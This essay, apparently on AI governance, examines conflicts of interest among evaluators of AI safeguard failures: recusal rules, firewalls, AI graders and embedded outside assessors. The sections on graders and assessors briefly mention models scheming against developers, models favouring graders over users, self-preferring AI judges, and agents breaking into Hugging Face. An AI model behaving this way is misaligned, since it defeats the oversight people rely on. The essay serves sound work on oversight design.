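The company could have somebody retest closed claims to find out which were valid. Even then, under the usual statistical conventions, it would need roughly 290 valid claims per judge to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a judge who misses 20% of them and one who misses 30%. If 30% of claims are valid, that means nearly a thousand claims per judge. By the time the company collected that many, the filter would have changed several times and the judges might have changed jobs.

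An expert's error rate alone can't distinguish bias from a lack of skill. An expert who misses 25% of valid claims may be highly skilled but biased, or fair but less skilled than people think. Training is the remedy for a lack of skill, but a biased judge needs to be replaced.

A fixed list helps most with ties that give an evaluator no relevant expertise. She learns nothing about the filter from being married to the product lead, reporting to the launch owner, expecting a bonus on release, or hoping to join the product team. An evaluator with such a tie may be highly skilled, but there is no reason to expect it, so on average the company loses little by removing her. It doesn't need to know how large the bias is, because even a small one justifies the rule.

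Building the filter is different because it gives an evaluator both knowledge of the filter and a stake in it. The company would need to weigh the two against each other without being able to measure either.

There is still an argument for putting builders on the list, because a builder can share at least some of his knowledge with an untied judge but can't free his own judgement from his stake. If an hour of his advice cut the untied judge's misses from 9 to 6, the company would get the same result as with the mildly biased expert, without having to find out how biased he is. Whether an hour would be enough depends on the filter. If it is so intricate that only its makers can tell a real failure from a quirk, the untied judge would just be repeating the builder's judgement.

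### A short list with a general test behind it

The sensible form for most AI companies is probably a mixture, closer to the judges' rule than to the current guidance for banks. An evaluator would not judge a claim about a model or safeguard if she:

1. designed, wrote or trained it, or wrote the disputed test, and either her work is still in use or she stopped less than 12 months ago;
2. has a spouse, partner, close relative or housemate on the product team, or such a tie to the person making the claim;
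3. reports, directly or through her manager, to someone who answers for the launch date;
4. will receive a payment that depends on this release;
5. has applied for or accepted a job on the product team.

The general test would cover any tie not on the list that an informed and disinterested colleague would expect to sway an evaluator on this claim. The list disqualifies five of the eight evaluators: the two builders, the test's author, the product lead's spouse and the launch owner's subordinate. The tuner must be assessed under the general test, so the company has two judges and perhaps a third who knows the filter well.

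People will argue most over the first item. Its opponents can say that it permanently shuts every long-serving expert out of their own work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) takes a middle position on a similar problem with outside auditing, where many potential experts hold equity in AI companies. It would let recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, but not lead the audit. The equivalent here would let a builder answer questions and propose attacks while someone else decides which attempts count and closes the ticket.

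Tuning falls under the general test because it ranges from changing one number to retraining the filter on thousands of new examples. A strict rule would list all tuning as automatically disqualifying and lose reviewers who made only small changes. The general test keeps those reviewers but leads to arguments about what counts as small. Since retraining is a way of building the filter, the first item on the list should cover it, and the general test should cover changes to settings.

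The IIA treats advice to the product team more flexibly, but it probably belongs on the list too, though only if the evaluator helped argue that this particular safeguard was ready. A broader rule would punish red teams for talking to engineers, which is a large part of their job.

Friendships and an evaluator's views on AI are too hard to define to go on a list of automatic disqualifications. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper about outside bodies that would check AI systems, considers disclosure and recusal adequate for financial conflicts but describes political and ideological conflicts as harder to identify and contain. It calls for research on when and how these conflicts sway evaluators. Without that research, a company that removed people for their general opinions would mostly be selecting the opinions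 it preferred. The general case-by-case test can still disqualify an evaluator who has publicly declared that the filter under review does or doesn't work.

Every item added to the list of automatic disqualifications makes exceptions more likely, and a company that makes them quietly is back to judging case by case, but without keeping a record. It should write the exception into the rule instead. An evaluator with a disqualifying tie could judge a claim only if no one else inside or outside the company could do so in time, even if the release were restricted in the meantime. A colleague without such a tie would then have to run further tests of her own before anyone closed the ticket. The launch owner should have no say in whether the exception applies.

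## Who decides on a disqualification and who takes the case over

Applying a disqualification list is mostly clerical, but somebody has to decide whether changing a model's settings eight months ago still disqualifies someone, and whether the company is so short of staff that people may judge models they built.

### Four possible deciders

A federal judge in the United States usually rules on requests to remove him from a case, and a company could likewise leave the decision to the evaluator. She knows more than anyone about her friendships and job hopes, and she can decide in a minute. But people badly underestimate their own bias, as Moore's advisers did. A one-way rule keeps most of the benefit by letting an evaluator take herself off any case if she gives a reason, but never letting her clear herself to stay. The company should still count recusals, because an evaluator might step aside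 to avoid telling a popular colleague that his filter doesn't work.

Her manager is a good source of facts, since he knows who understands the filter and who is free this week. But he is poorly placed to decide whether to disqualify her, because he may also be responsible for the launch, and even if he isn't, he has to reassign the ticket whenever someone is removed.

A compliance officer, whose job is to check that the company follows the law and its own rules, usually has no stake in a particular filter. She can keep disclosures about marriages and job applications private from the product team, and she sees enough cases to treat the cyber and biology teams alike. She won't know whether a threshold has anything to do with split messages, but she can ask an engineer who has no tie to the filter. However, an officer who also approves releases, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does,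 would be choosing who may report problems with her own decision.

A board committee is furthest from the launch and slowest to act, and its part-time members learn about the filter from executives. It is the right body to decide when the person with the tie is the chief executive, the head of safety or the compliance officer, since nobody below them can comfortably rule on it. OpenAI has agreed to a similar route for outsiders. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, disputes over access or redactions go first to a contact at the company, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, so an executive can't hold a complaint back. An evaluator who thinks the company removed her improperly should also be able to go directly to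 the board committee.

For everyday claims the compliance officer is probably the best choice, with a named deputy for cases in which she has a tie herself.

### How universities judge their own scientists

American universities have a similar problem when someone accuses one of their scientists of faking data. The university investigates the accusation, even though it employs the scientist and shares the credit for the work. 42 CFR Part 93 sets the rules for these investigations at institutions that receive research money from the US Public Health Service. The Department of Health and Human Services revised the rules in 2024, and institutions have had to follow the new version since January 2026.

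An official first assesses whether the allegation is specific and credible enough to pursue. An inquiry, normally completed within 90 days, then reviews whether the evidence warrants a full investigation. The investigation should take no more than 180 days, though the institution can ask the government for more time. The previous limits were 60 and 120 days.

The institution must have a research integrity officer run the process and a different person, the institutional deciding official, make the final determination. It must also take precautions against unresolved personal, professional or financial conflicts between the people carrying out the proceedings and the accused scientist, the witnesses, or the person who made the allegation. An AI company that checks whether an evaluator is close to the filter's builders could easily forget that she might equally be a friend or rival of the outside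 researcher who made the allegation.

If the official drops an allegation at the first stage, the rules also require the institution to keep enough documentation for the government to review the reasons later. Similarly, for a ticket closed as "could not reproduce", an evaluator could record how many attempts they made, with which requests, and on which version of the model. Institutions must also secure the relevant records by the time they notify the scientist. A company could do the same by saving the filter's current version and logs before its builders hear of the claim, since a well-meant repair might make the failure impossible to reproduce.

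None of this removes the university's interest in the result, which can affect its reputation and grants. As an outside check, the government's Office of Research Integrity receives the record of each investigation and can ask for more, and the department can make its own findings. An AI company has no such office above it, so the universities' example supports letting insiders investigate much more than it supports letting them make the final decision. The universities' timetable wouldn't work for us either, because even the inquiry may take ten times as long as the nine days before our launch.

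### Reasons, deadlines and waivers

A decision to remove an evaluator, or to keep her after someone has questioned a tie, should be recorded in writing. Two or three sentences are enough to name the tie, the rule, the person who decided, and anything the evaluator may still do, such as suggesting attacks. An auditor could then compare the decisions and check whether the same tie led to the same result in the week before a launch as in a quieter period.

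With nine days left, one working day is a reasonable limit for deciding who should look at the claim. Meanwhile, a colleague without a conflict of interest should start reproducing the failure so that the decision doesn't delay testing.

It is harder to say what should happen if the day passes without a decision. Letting the evaluator stay by default would encourage stalling by anyone who wants a friendly judge, while removing her by default would let anyone get rid of a strict judge just by complaining. The default could depend on who or what raised the doubt. If the company's records or her own form show a possible tie, she would stay off the case until the compliance officer clears her. If the product team raised the objection, she would carry on until the officer upholds it.

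Rarely, only someone with a disqualifying tie can judge a claim in time. A waiver for this case should cover that one claim and expire when the ticket closes. The person granting it should name the colleague who will run the further tests, and the company should tell the outside researcher that it has made an exception. The board should see the total number of waivers. If the company waived its rule for 12 of 40 claims in a quarter, for example, it needs to train more evaluators.

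### When the product team objects to a strict evaluator

Product teams learn quickly which evaluators are strict. Suppose that, of the two evaluators with no particular tie, Ana rates five in ten disputed claims as severe and Ben rates two in ten. Random assignment would give the product team a severe rating 35% of the time. If the team could have Ana removed whenever she was assigned the ticket, the rate would fall to 20%. The team would be choosing its own judge whether Ana is too harsh or Ben is too lenient, and nobody could tell from the ticket log which is true.

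Parties in court also try to remove judges whose rulings they dislike. Under *Liteky v. United States* (US Supreme Court, 1994), a judge's rulings alone are almost never a good enough reason to remove the judge for bias. A company could apply the same principle, so that no number of severe ratings in past cases would count as a conflict of interest. An objection would have to state a checkable fact, for example that Ana applied to join the product team in May and the team turned her down.

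The team should have one day to object after it learns who has the ticket, so that it can't wait to see the rating first. It should have no part in choosing the replacement. If Ana and Ben are the only eligible evaluators, the team could choose Ben by objecting to Ana, so the replacement would have to come from a red team working on other hazards or from outside the company. If the team invites Ana to a design meeting about the filter after the claim arrives, it shouldn't be able to cite the meeting as a reason to remove her.

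Some objections will be right. A rejected application could plausibly cause a grudge, and the product team may be the only people who know about it. Universities often let an accused scientist object to a proposed committee member, and the university then rules on the objection. The outside researcher should have the same right, but she needs more help to use it because she doesn't know who works with whom. The company could tell her which ties the evaluator has declared without naming the evaluator.

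### The rule of necessity

In *United States v. Will* (1980), every available judge had a financial interest in the result. Thirteen federal judges had sued over laws by which Congress blocked or reduced pay rises for senior officials, including judges, in four successive years. Read literally, the disqualification statute's rule on financial interests would have disqualified every federal judge, including the Supreme Court justices.

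The Supreme Court heard the case anyway. It relied on the rule of necessity, a common-law doctrine it traced back to 1430, which lets a judge with an interest in a case hear it if nobody else can. The Court concluded that Congress had not meant to abolish the doctrine, because the statute exists to give people a fair forum and applying it here would have left them with none. The justices ruled for the judges on two of the four years and for the government on the other two.

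A company might claim the same excuse, since all eight evaluators own its shares and one of them has to judge. It would need the excuse only for a finding big enough to move the share price, such as one on a major danger threshold. Even then, the comparison with *Will* fails because outside evaluators could judge instead. METR has already reviewed part of one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Illinois will require large developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

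The company can reply that outsiders don't know enough to judge the model. This is often true, but the company decides how much they may see, and if it refuses them access, it has created the necessity itself. Lack of time is a better excuse, since there are few competent outside evaluators and none may be free when needed. Even then, the company can usually restrict the release and wait for one, whereas the Supreme Court could not have found a judge without a conflict by waiting.

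The rule of necessity also excuses only a conflict of interest that everyone who could take the case shares. It might let an evaluator who owns company shares judge a claim, but it wouldn't let the person who built the filter do so while a colleague whose only conflict is owning shares is available.

### Replacements inside the company

Ana and Ben are the obvious people to take over the claim, though neither knows the filter well. A red team that tests for biological hazards could lend a third person, who would know how to choose the number of attempts and rate severity but would need time to learn how this filter works.

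The builder can still propose attacks and provide information, but he has no vote. The evaluator without a conflict of interest should try the reported trick and write down her results before she talks to him, because his explanation will shape what she looks for. He should write down his suggestions and any comments on her draft and attach them to the ticket.

The evaluator also needs a rule for things the builder tells her that she can't see for herself, for example that another safeguard would catch the split messages further along. The agreement between OpenAI and Apollo Research has a useful one. According to Zvi, who writes a newsletter on AI, Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. A company could leave out the attestation, which gives the party under review some control over the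 evidence, and count the builder's statement only once the evaluator has confirmed it independently.

Internal audit staff are better suited to checking the process than to attacking a filter. But they can take charge of a claim when the head of the red team has a conflict of interest, and hire a specialist for the technical work. There is a separate dispute over whether any audit team on the company's payroll can be independent enough.

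### An AI model as grader

An AI model has no family on the product team, receives no bonus, and can make repeated attempts without impatience. Rechecking 400 closed tickets with 60 attempts on each would take a person 400 hours at one minute per answer. A model could read the answers far faster.

But a model may rate its own work, or work like its own, too highly. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou et al., 2025) compared ratings by nine AI judges with ratings by human experts. Some of the judges, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, systematically gave too high scores to their own outputs and to those of other models from the same family. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that mistakes are becoming more alike as models improve. Using a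 rival developer's model would therefore avoid the bias towards the same family, but the two models might still miss the same errors. The studies tested models that are now old, and they measured ratings of answers, not rulings on failed safeguards. Still, a grader that resembles the filter could well overlook the same split messages.

Another reason for caution is that AI agents can get the analysis wrong. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident", according to Mother Jones. The model under judgement may also learn to please a grader. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded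 Evaluations* (2026) summarises earlier work with OpenAI, which found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, proceeds.

An AI grader can also reflect a person's conflict of interest, because whoever writes its instructions decides what counts as harmful. The model's builder therefore shouldn't write them. It makes sense to use the grader to repeat attempts and flag closed tickets that deserve a second look, while someone without a conflict checks a sample of its ratings and makes the decision.

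### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

Outside assessors offer "additional protections against self-confirmation", according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting *embedded evaluators*, who are outsiders with employee-like access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same.

Six days later Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will red-team models, test safeguards and assess whether models pursue the aims their developers intend (alignment), according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

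On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the companies they assess and no payment that depends on their findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture seems to fail the first condition. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two firms also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A damning public report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's business.

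Anthropic presents this experience as a strength because Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice. It is paying for the work directly because of its "importance and urgency", but accepts that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. It notes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. The deal isn't exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic's promise to bring in other evaluators within weeks.

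A large customer such as Accenture has some advantages as a judge. Accenture doesn't depend on a single AI company for its income, so it would pass one of the tests Anthropic sets for reviewers of its Risk Reports. It also has its own reasons to want to know about faults in a tool it relies on. But a customer can raise a fault privately and have it fixed, so Accenture has much less reason to publish problems than to find them.

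METR, which now has a team inside Anthropic too, doesn't have Accenture's commercial ties. Critics including former White House AI adviser David Sacks still question its independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff, though METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

Companies can also influence the published text. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final version. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

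### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR.

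Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies it. Wang warned remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders could be fired next.

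OpenAI rejects this account. It says that an investigation confirmed that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, and that it fired nobody for raising safety concerns. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also claims that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. OpenAI called it a "significant breach of trust" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). The researchers also wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, urging it to keep working with outside evaluators, and OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations.

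The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, and a company may have legitimate reasons to keep such details private. The dispute shows why written reasons matter when a company removes someone from safety work. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* forbids retaliation against staff who speak up, but that ban is hard to enforce if the employee never learns what she is accused of. OpenAI could have given its evidence confidentially to the committee, or to someone else who had no part in the decision, and perhaps it did.

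### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, attesting to what employees say, publishing results, and handling conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the announcement came in the same week that California sued OpenAI, alleging a "loss of control" in about 80 incidents. The terms differ from one assessor to the next:

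| Assessor | Task | Limits and ties |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI pre-approves the staff they may interview, and can withhold material on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty |
| METR | Looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed; a second one, on monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
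| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI decides on requests for more access; Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyses the inside of models to monitor training and fix faults | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers; OpenAI reportedly considered buying the firm for over $5 billion, and Goodfire declined |

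Zvi points out that Goodfire looks more like a contractor than a judge. He also observes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like".

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to interview people who aren't on the approved list, and can ask the company for a statement about things they have learned informally. The three dismissed researchers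 see the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalls asking colleagues, in the week he left, why they were haggling with outside auditors over small improvements in access when Altman had already publicly promised that access.

The four do have some protections. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affected its conclusions. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, and its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee. Readers of these reports should at least be able to tell where evidence is missing.

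Under one clause, OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This approval power brings back the problem of the strict evaluator. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, criticises the company for having such control over research teams. Screening for security is reasonable, because these people will see unreleased models. But the company under assessment shouldn't rule on its assessors' conflicts, for the same reason that a product team shouldn't rule on Ana's. Transluce or a third party could decide on conflicts instead and publish the result.

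### The evaluators' own conflicts

Outside evaluators have ties too. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI included stress-testing training methods meant to prevent *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. It will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls. Its staff know the subject from their previous work, but they may also have formed a view of the methods they helped study. Under the rules proposed earlier for internal evaluators, a company would have to ask whether Apollo had only tested those methods or had helped argue that they were ready.

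The main attempt at a common standard is AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce will use to document the conditions of its pilot. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's conflict rules have large gaps. He says they miss recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and are too lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues. They also can't deal with an evaluator who goes easy on a company in the hope of doing its next assessment. Bak-Coleman is a hostile and often satirical critic, but the gaps he lists are much like those in Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers.

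The hope of being invited back may be the hardest of these to remove, since even an unpaid evaluator needs access to do its work. A developer could weaken it by agreeing to several assessments in advance, so that an evaluator who writes a harsh first report still gets to do the second. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least quarterly, which would have a similar effect if the company couldn't easily end the contract. They also think evaluators should get any information they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and explains it to them.

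To address conflicts that arise from payment, LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes that governments require developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers lose money if they underrate a danger, whereas an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may not. But insurers usually set prices from past losses, and there are few from the worst kinds of AI accident.

None of the autumn 2026 agreements would clearly hand the split-message claim to an outsider. The assessors at OpenAI have fixed subjects, and Accenture's remit covers safeguards in general, with many details unsettled. A company that wanted an outsider to take over individual claims would need to sign up a tester before the next claim arrived and give her working accounts, a copy of the filter's settings, and the right to say publicly that the company had refused a request of hers.

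## Building a firewall between evaluators and product teams

Disqualification applies to one claim at a time. If a company reassigns the split-message claim from the man who built the filter to Ana, she keeps the same manager, salary and testing budget. If the vice-president who answers for the launch date controls all three, he can influence every ticket she handles without knowing that any particular one exists. A firewall removes that influence in advance, but she keeps her shares, so she will still gain when the model sells.

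### Manager, pay and budget

The reporting line matters most when an evaluator has bad news. If she works for the launch owner, she has to report a severe rating to the person whose launch it threatens, and he can ask for another week of tests or softer wording before anyone else reads it. A company can move the red team under an executive with no release to deliver, and let the team's head take a rating to a board committee if that executive holds it back. The committee's directors are part-time and can't run the team, so they would hear only the disputes.

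Evaluators who no longer attend the product team's meetings may learn late that someone has replaced a component, and spend days attacking a version that nobody will ship. The easiest way to get around the new reporting line is to let the launch manager decide which tickets an evaluator handles first, even though she reports to the head of safety. Both teams also ultimately report to the chief executive, who usually wants the launch too.

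Product managers can also influence evaluators through hiring and pay, though more slowly than through direct pressure. If they help choose who joins the red team and who gets promoted, after a few years the team will consist of people they like, and nobody will need to pressure an evaluator. A company can prevent this by having a panel with no product managers decide hiring, appraisals and bonuses. It then has to give evaluators something in place of the release bonus, because if engineers can earn an extra fifth of their salary when a model ships and evaluators can't, good evaluators will apply to become engineers.

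Paying evaluators for each failure they find would only reverse the bias. Paying them for accuracy, as in Gujarat, would be safer, though repeated tests of a language model agree less closely than repeated emissions readings from a chimney. Product managers can still influence the panel through peer feedback, which the panel will want because it sees little of the evaluators' daily work.

A separate budget protects the tests. Sixty attempts on every claim take staff, accounts and computing power, and a product team that controls any of these can weaken the testing even if it agrees that testing is important. The drawback is that some capacity sits idle between launches. A separate budget also fails to protect the tests if the red team has its full allowance of computing time but the launch jobs always run first. The company should therefore count the hours that evaluators received before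 the launch as well as the hours it promised them. Schuett proposes that internal auditors report to the board any refusal of access, so that the board can press managers to grant it. A red team could do the same when its computing time arrives late.

### Judging without repairing

Suppose Ana confirms the claim. By now she understands the failure better than anyone, and she suggests that the filter read the whole conversation instead of one message at a time. If the product team adopts her idea, she will be judging her own design when the repaired filter comes back for testing.

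*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports a warning from a workshop of 22 experts that one organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. The same reasoning applies to individuals. Ana should describe the failure, the product team should design the repair, and Ben should test it. If the team has only two eligible evaluators, this takes both of them. If Ana has an idea for the repair that is too good to waste, she can offer it and then not evaluate later claims about this filter.

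Product teams can get round this rule by asking questions. If an engineer asks Ana "would this pass?" after every change and she answers each time, she ends up designing his filter through her rejections. She should give him written criteria once and test the finished version.

Industrial inspection has allowed in-house judges on similar terms. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for bodies that inspect products and installations, recognised units that inspect only for their parent company. Such a unit had to be separate and identifiable, and its staff could not design, make or maintain the things they inspected. The standard also allowed less separation between departments in companies that both make and inspect things, but the same person still could not normally design and inspect the same item. Someone who builds a filter and closes tickets about it would fail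 even that looser test.

### Protection from retaliation

If a product team punishes an evaluator for a severe rating, her colleagues will notice. Protecting her means that nobody on the product side can start or vote on her dismissal, demotion or transfer, and that she gets written reasons for any such decision. One of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 says he never received any. These protections also make it slower to remove a careless evaluator.

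Open retaliation is the easiest kind to catch. An evaluator who gets dull assignments, a middling appraisal a year later or a place near the top of the redundancy list may never be able to connect this treatment with the rating she gave. The company could compare the pay rises of strict and lenient evaluators, but with only eight evaluators the comparison would prove very little.

### Letting knowledge through without pressure

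All these separations leave the evaluator less informed. She needs the product team's logs and settings, its guesses about why split messages get through, and its willingness to answer questions after hours. Engineers who come to see the red team as inspectors may answer only the question she asked.

Information barriers have to let this knowledge through while keeping out pressure on the evaluator. They also have to keep her tests from the product team, since a team that sees her sixty requests can teach the filter to block those sixty. For outside auditors, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends test environments that the company can neither watch nor influence, for the same reason. Inside a company, the traffic could work like this:

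| What passes | To whom | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Settings, code history and logs | Evaluator | Standing access, so that she doesn't have to ask |
| Launch date and sales forecasts | Evaluator | Only from her own manager, and only if the tests depend on them |
| The exact requests she tried | Product team | A sample once she has rated the claim, with the rest held back to test the repair |
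| Factual passages of her draft | Product team | Without the rating, and with every correction on file |
| The rating | Product team | At the same time as everybody else who receives it |

The launch date is the hardest item to keep from an evaluator, because half the company probably knows it. Making sure nobody asks her about it is more useful than hiding it.

American stock analysts follow a similar rule for drafts. An analyst may send parts of a draft report to the company it describes for fact-checking, but not the summary, the rating or the target price. Legal or compliance staff must receive the complete draft first, and an analyst who then wants to change the rating must justify the change in writing and get their permission. If Ana softens a rating after the product team corrects one of her facts, somebody without a stake in the launch should likewise see both versions.

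Companies negotiating a merger sometimes use a "clean team", whose members see confidential material but stay out of decisions that it could distort. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions clean teams as a model for auditors' access. An AI company could apply the idea in reverse by lending the evaluators one engineer who works on filters while they assess a claim. The engineer would answer their questions but not judge the claim, and would stay out of launch meetings until the claim's ticket closed.

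Another way to get engineers to share what they know is to have the product team write down why it thinks the filter is good enough, with its evidence, and have the evaluators try to refute the argument. This gives the product team a reason to disclose what it knows, although it will choose the evidence that helps its case. Some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe favoured a similar division, in which developers produce a baseline model of the risks and outside evaluators challenge it.

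### Stock analysts and bankers

Economists have closely studied the firewall between the analysts who recommend shares and the bankers who help companies sell them. In the late 1990s, the large American investment banks earned fees from selling companies' shares while their own analysts told investors whether to buy them. Bankers influenced what analysts earned. Regulators accused the banks of publishing flattering research to win business.

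*Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), a notice from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, reports that twelve banks and two individuals settled, and that court judgments in 2003 and 2004 bound the banks to a list of undertakings. The settlement was worth $875 million, according to Roland's *US SEC backs off its part in a 2003 conflict-of-interest settlement* (2025).

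The undertakings covered most parts of a firewall. Research and banking had separate reporting lines, bankers lost their say over analysts' pay and the research budget, and analysts could no longer help pitch for banking business. Lawyers or compliance staff had to sit in on many conversations between the two sides, an arrangement known as chaperoning. Freshfields' *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) adds that the banks had to fund independent research and publish standard disclosures.

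Brokers that had not settled were subject only to industry-wide rules, which also barred bankers from shaping reports or setting analysts' pay (FINRA, 2015). FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, later replaced those rules with Rule 2241. Firms must now keep research separate from investment banking in supervision, budgets and pay, and may not promise favourable coverage, according to FINRA's *Research Analyst Rules*. A committee without bankers reviews analysts' pay every year and must consider the quality of their research.

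*Buys, Holds, and Sells* (Barber, Lehavy and colleagues, 2006) found that "buy" ratings fell from 74% of all ratings in mid-2000 to 42% in mid-2003. But the fall began long before the settlement, while share prices were collapsing, so the reforms can explain only part of it.

*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compared analysts whose banks had business ties to the companies they covered with analysts whose banks did not. After the reforms, analysts with such ties were no longer more likely than others to be optimistic about those companies. They were still reluctant to be pessimistic, however, and recommendations as a whole became less informative. This pattern should worry red teams, because a firewall may discourage evaluators from praising a weak filter, which leaves a record, but do much less to stop them from deciding not to pursue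 a failure.

Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017), in *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias*, found that analysts' bias towards banking clients fell substantially at the banks that had settled but persisted at large banks subject only to the industry-wide rules. The settling banks had stronger firewalls, but they had also paid penalties and were under a court order, so the study can't show how much the firewalls achieved on their own. It does suggest that general rules about managing conflicts were not enough by themselves.

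In December 2014 FINRA fined ten firms a total of $43.5 million for letting their analysts help compete for a planned share sale by the retailer Toys "R" Us, in effect by offering favourable coverage. Seven of the ten were already bound by the settlement. No banker had to rewrite a report, because the analysts had let the client know their views before it chose a bank. A product team could do something similar by asking an evaluator, before she has tested anything, whether she expects to have serious concerns.

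The banks also complained that the settlement's rules got in the way of harmless everyday contact, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025). Their examples included a banker listening silently to an analyst's call with a company's managers, and a banker telling an analyst that a client wanted an introduction. They preferred Rule 2241, under which a firm designs its own barriers and procedures and may allow such contact if it manages the conflicts.

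In December 2025 the SEC agreed to end the settlement's remaining undertakings, subject to court approval. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, argued that they had always been temporary, pending rules for every firm, as FINRA reported in January 2026. The industry's lobby group, SIFMA, took the same view of the settlement's history in *Form Meets Function* (2025) and also asked FINRA to modernise Rule 2241. The SEC cited the newer rule and the public interest, but gave no evidence that the bias had gone. Corwin and colleagues studied the weaker rules that came before Rule 2241, which goes further in places. It covers information barriers and retaliation against analysts, among other topics, according to the National Law Review. Nobody yet knows whether the settling banks' research will stay as balanced without the court order.

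An AI company could hardly copy the use of chaperones. Evaluators and engineers may need to talk twenty times a day during a claim, and a compliance officer who sat in on every conversation would have time for nothing else. Reading a single written channel for each ticket afterwards would take far less of her time, though it wouldn't include what people say at lunch.

### Boeing's in-house certifiers

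Some Boeing employees judge their own company's product on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA can't check every part of a new airliner's design, so it authorises manufacturers to appoint staff who check whether the design meets its rules. The manufacturer pays them. The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually, and they dealt with the agency directly. From 2009, Boeing ran them as its own unit, and they dealt with the FAA through Boeing managers.

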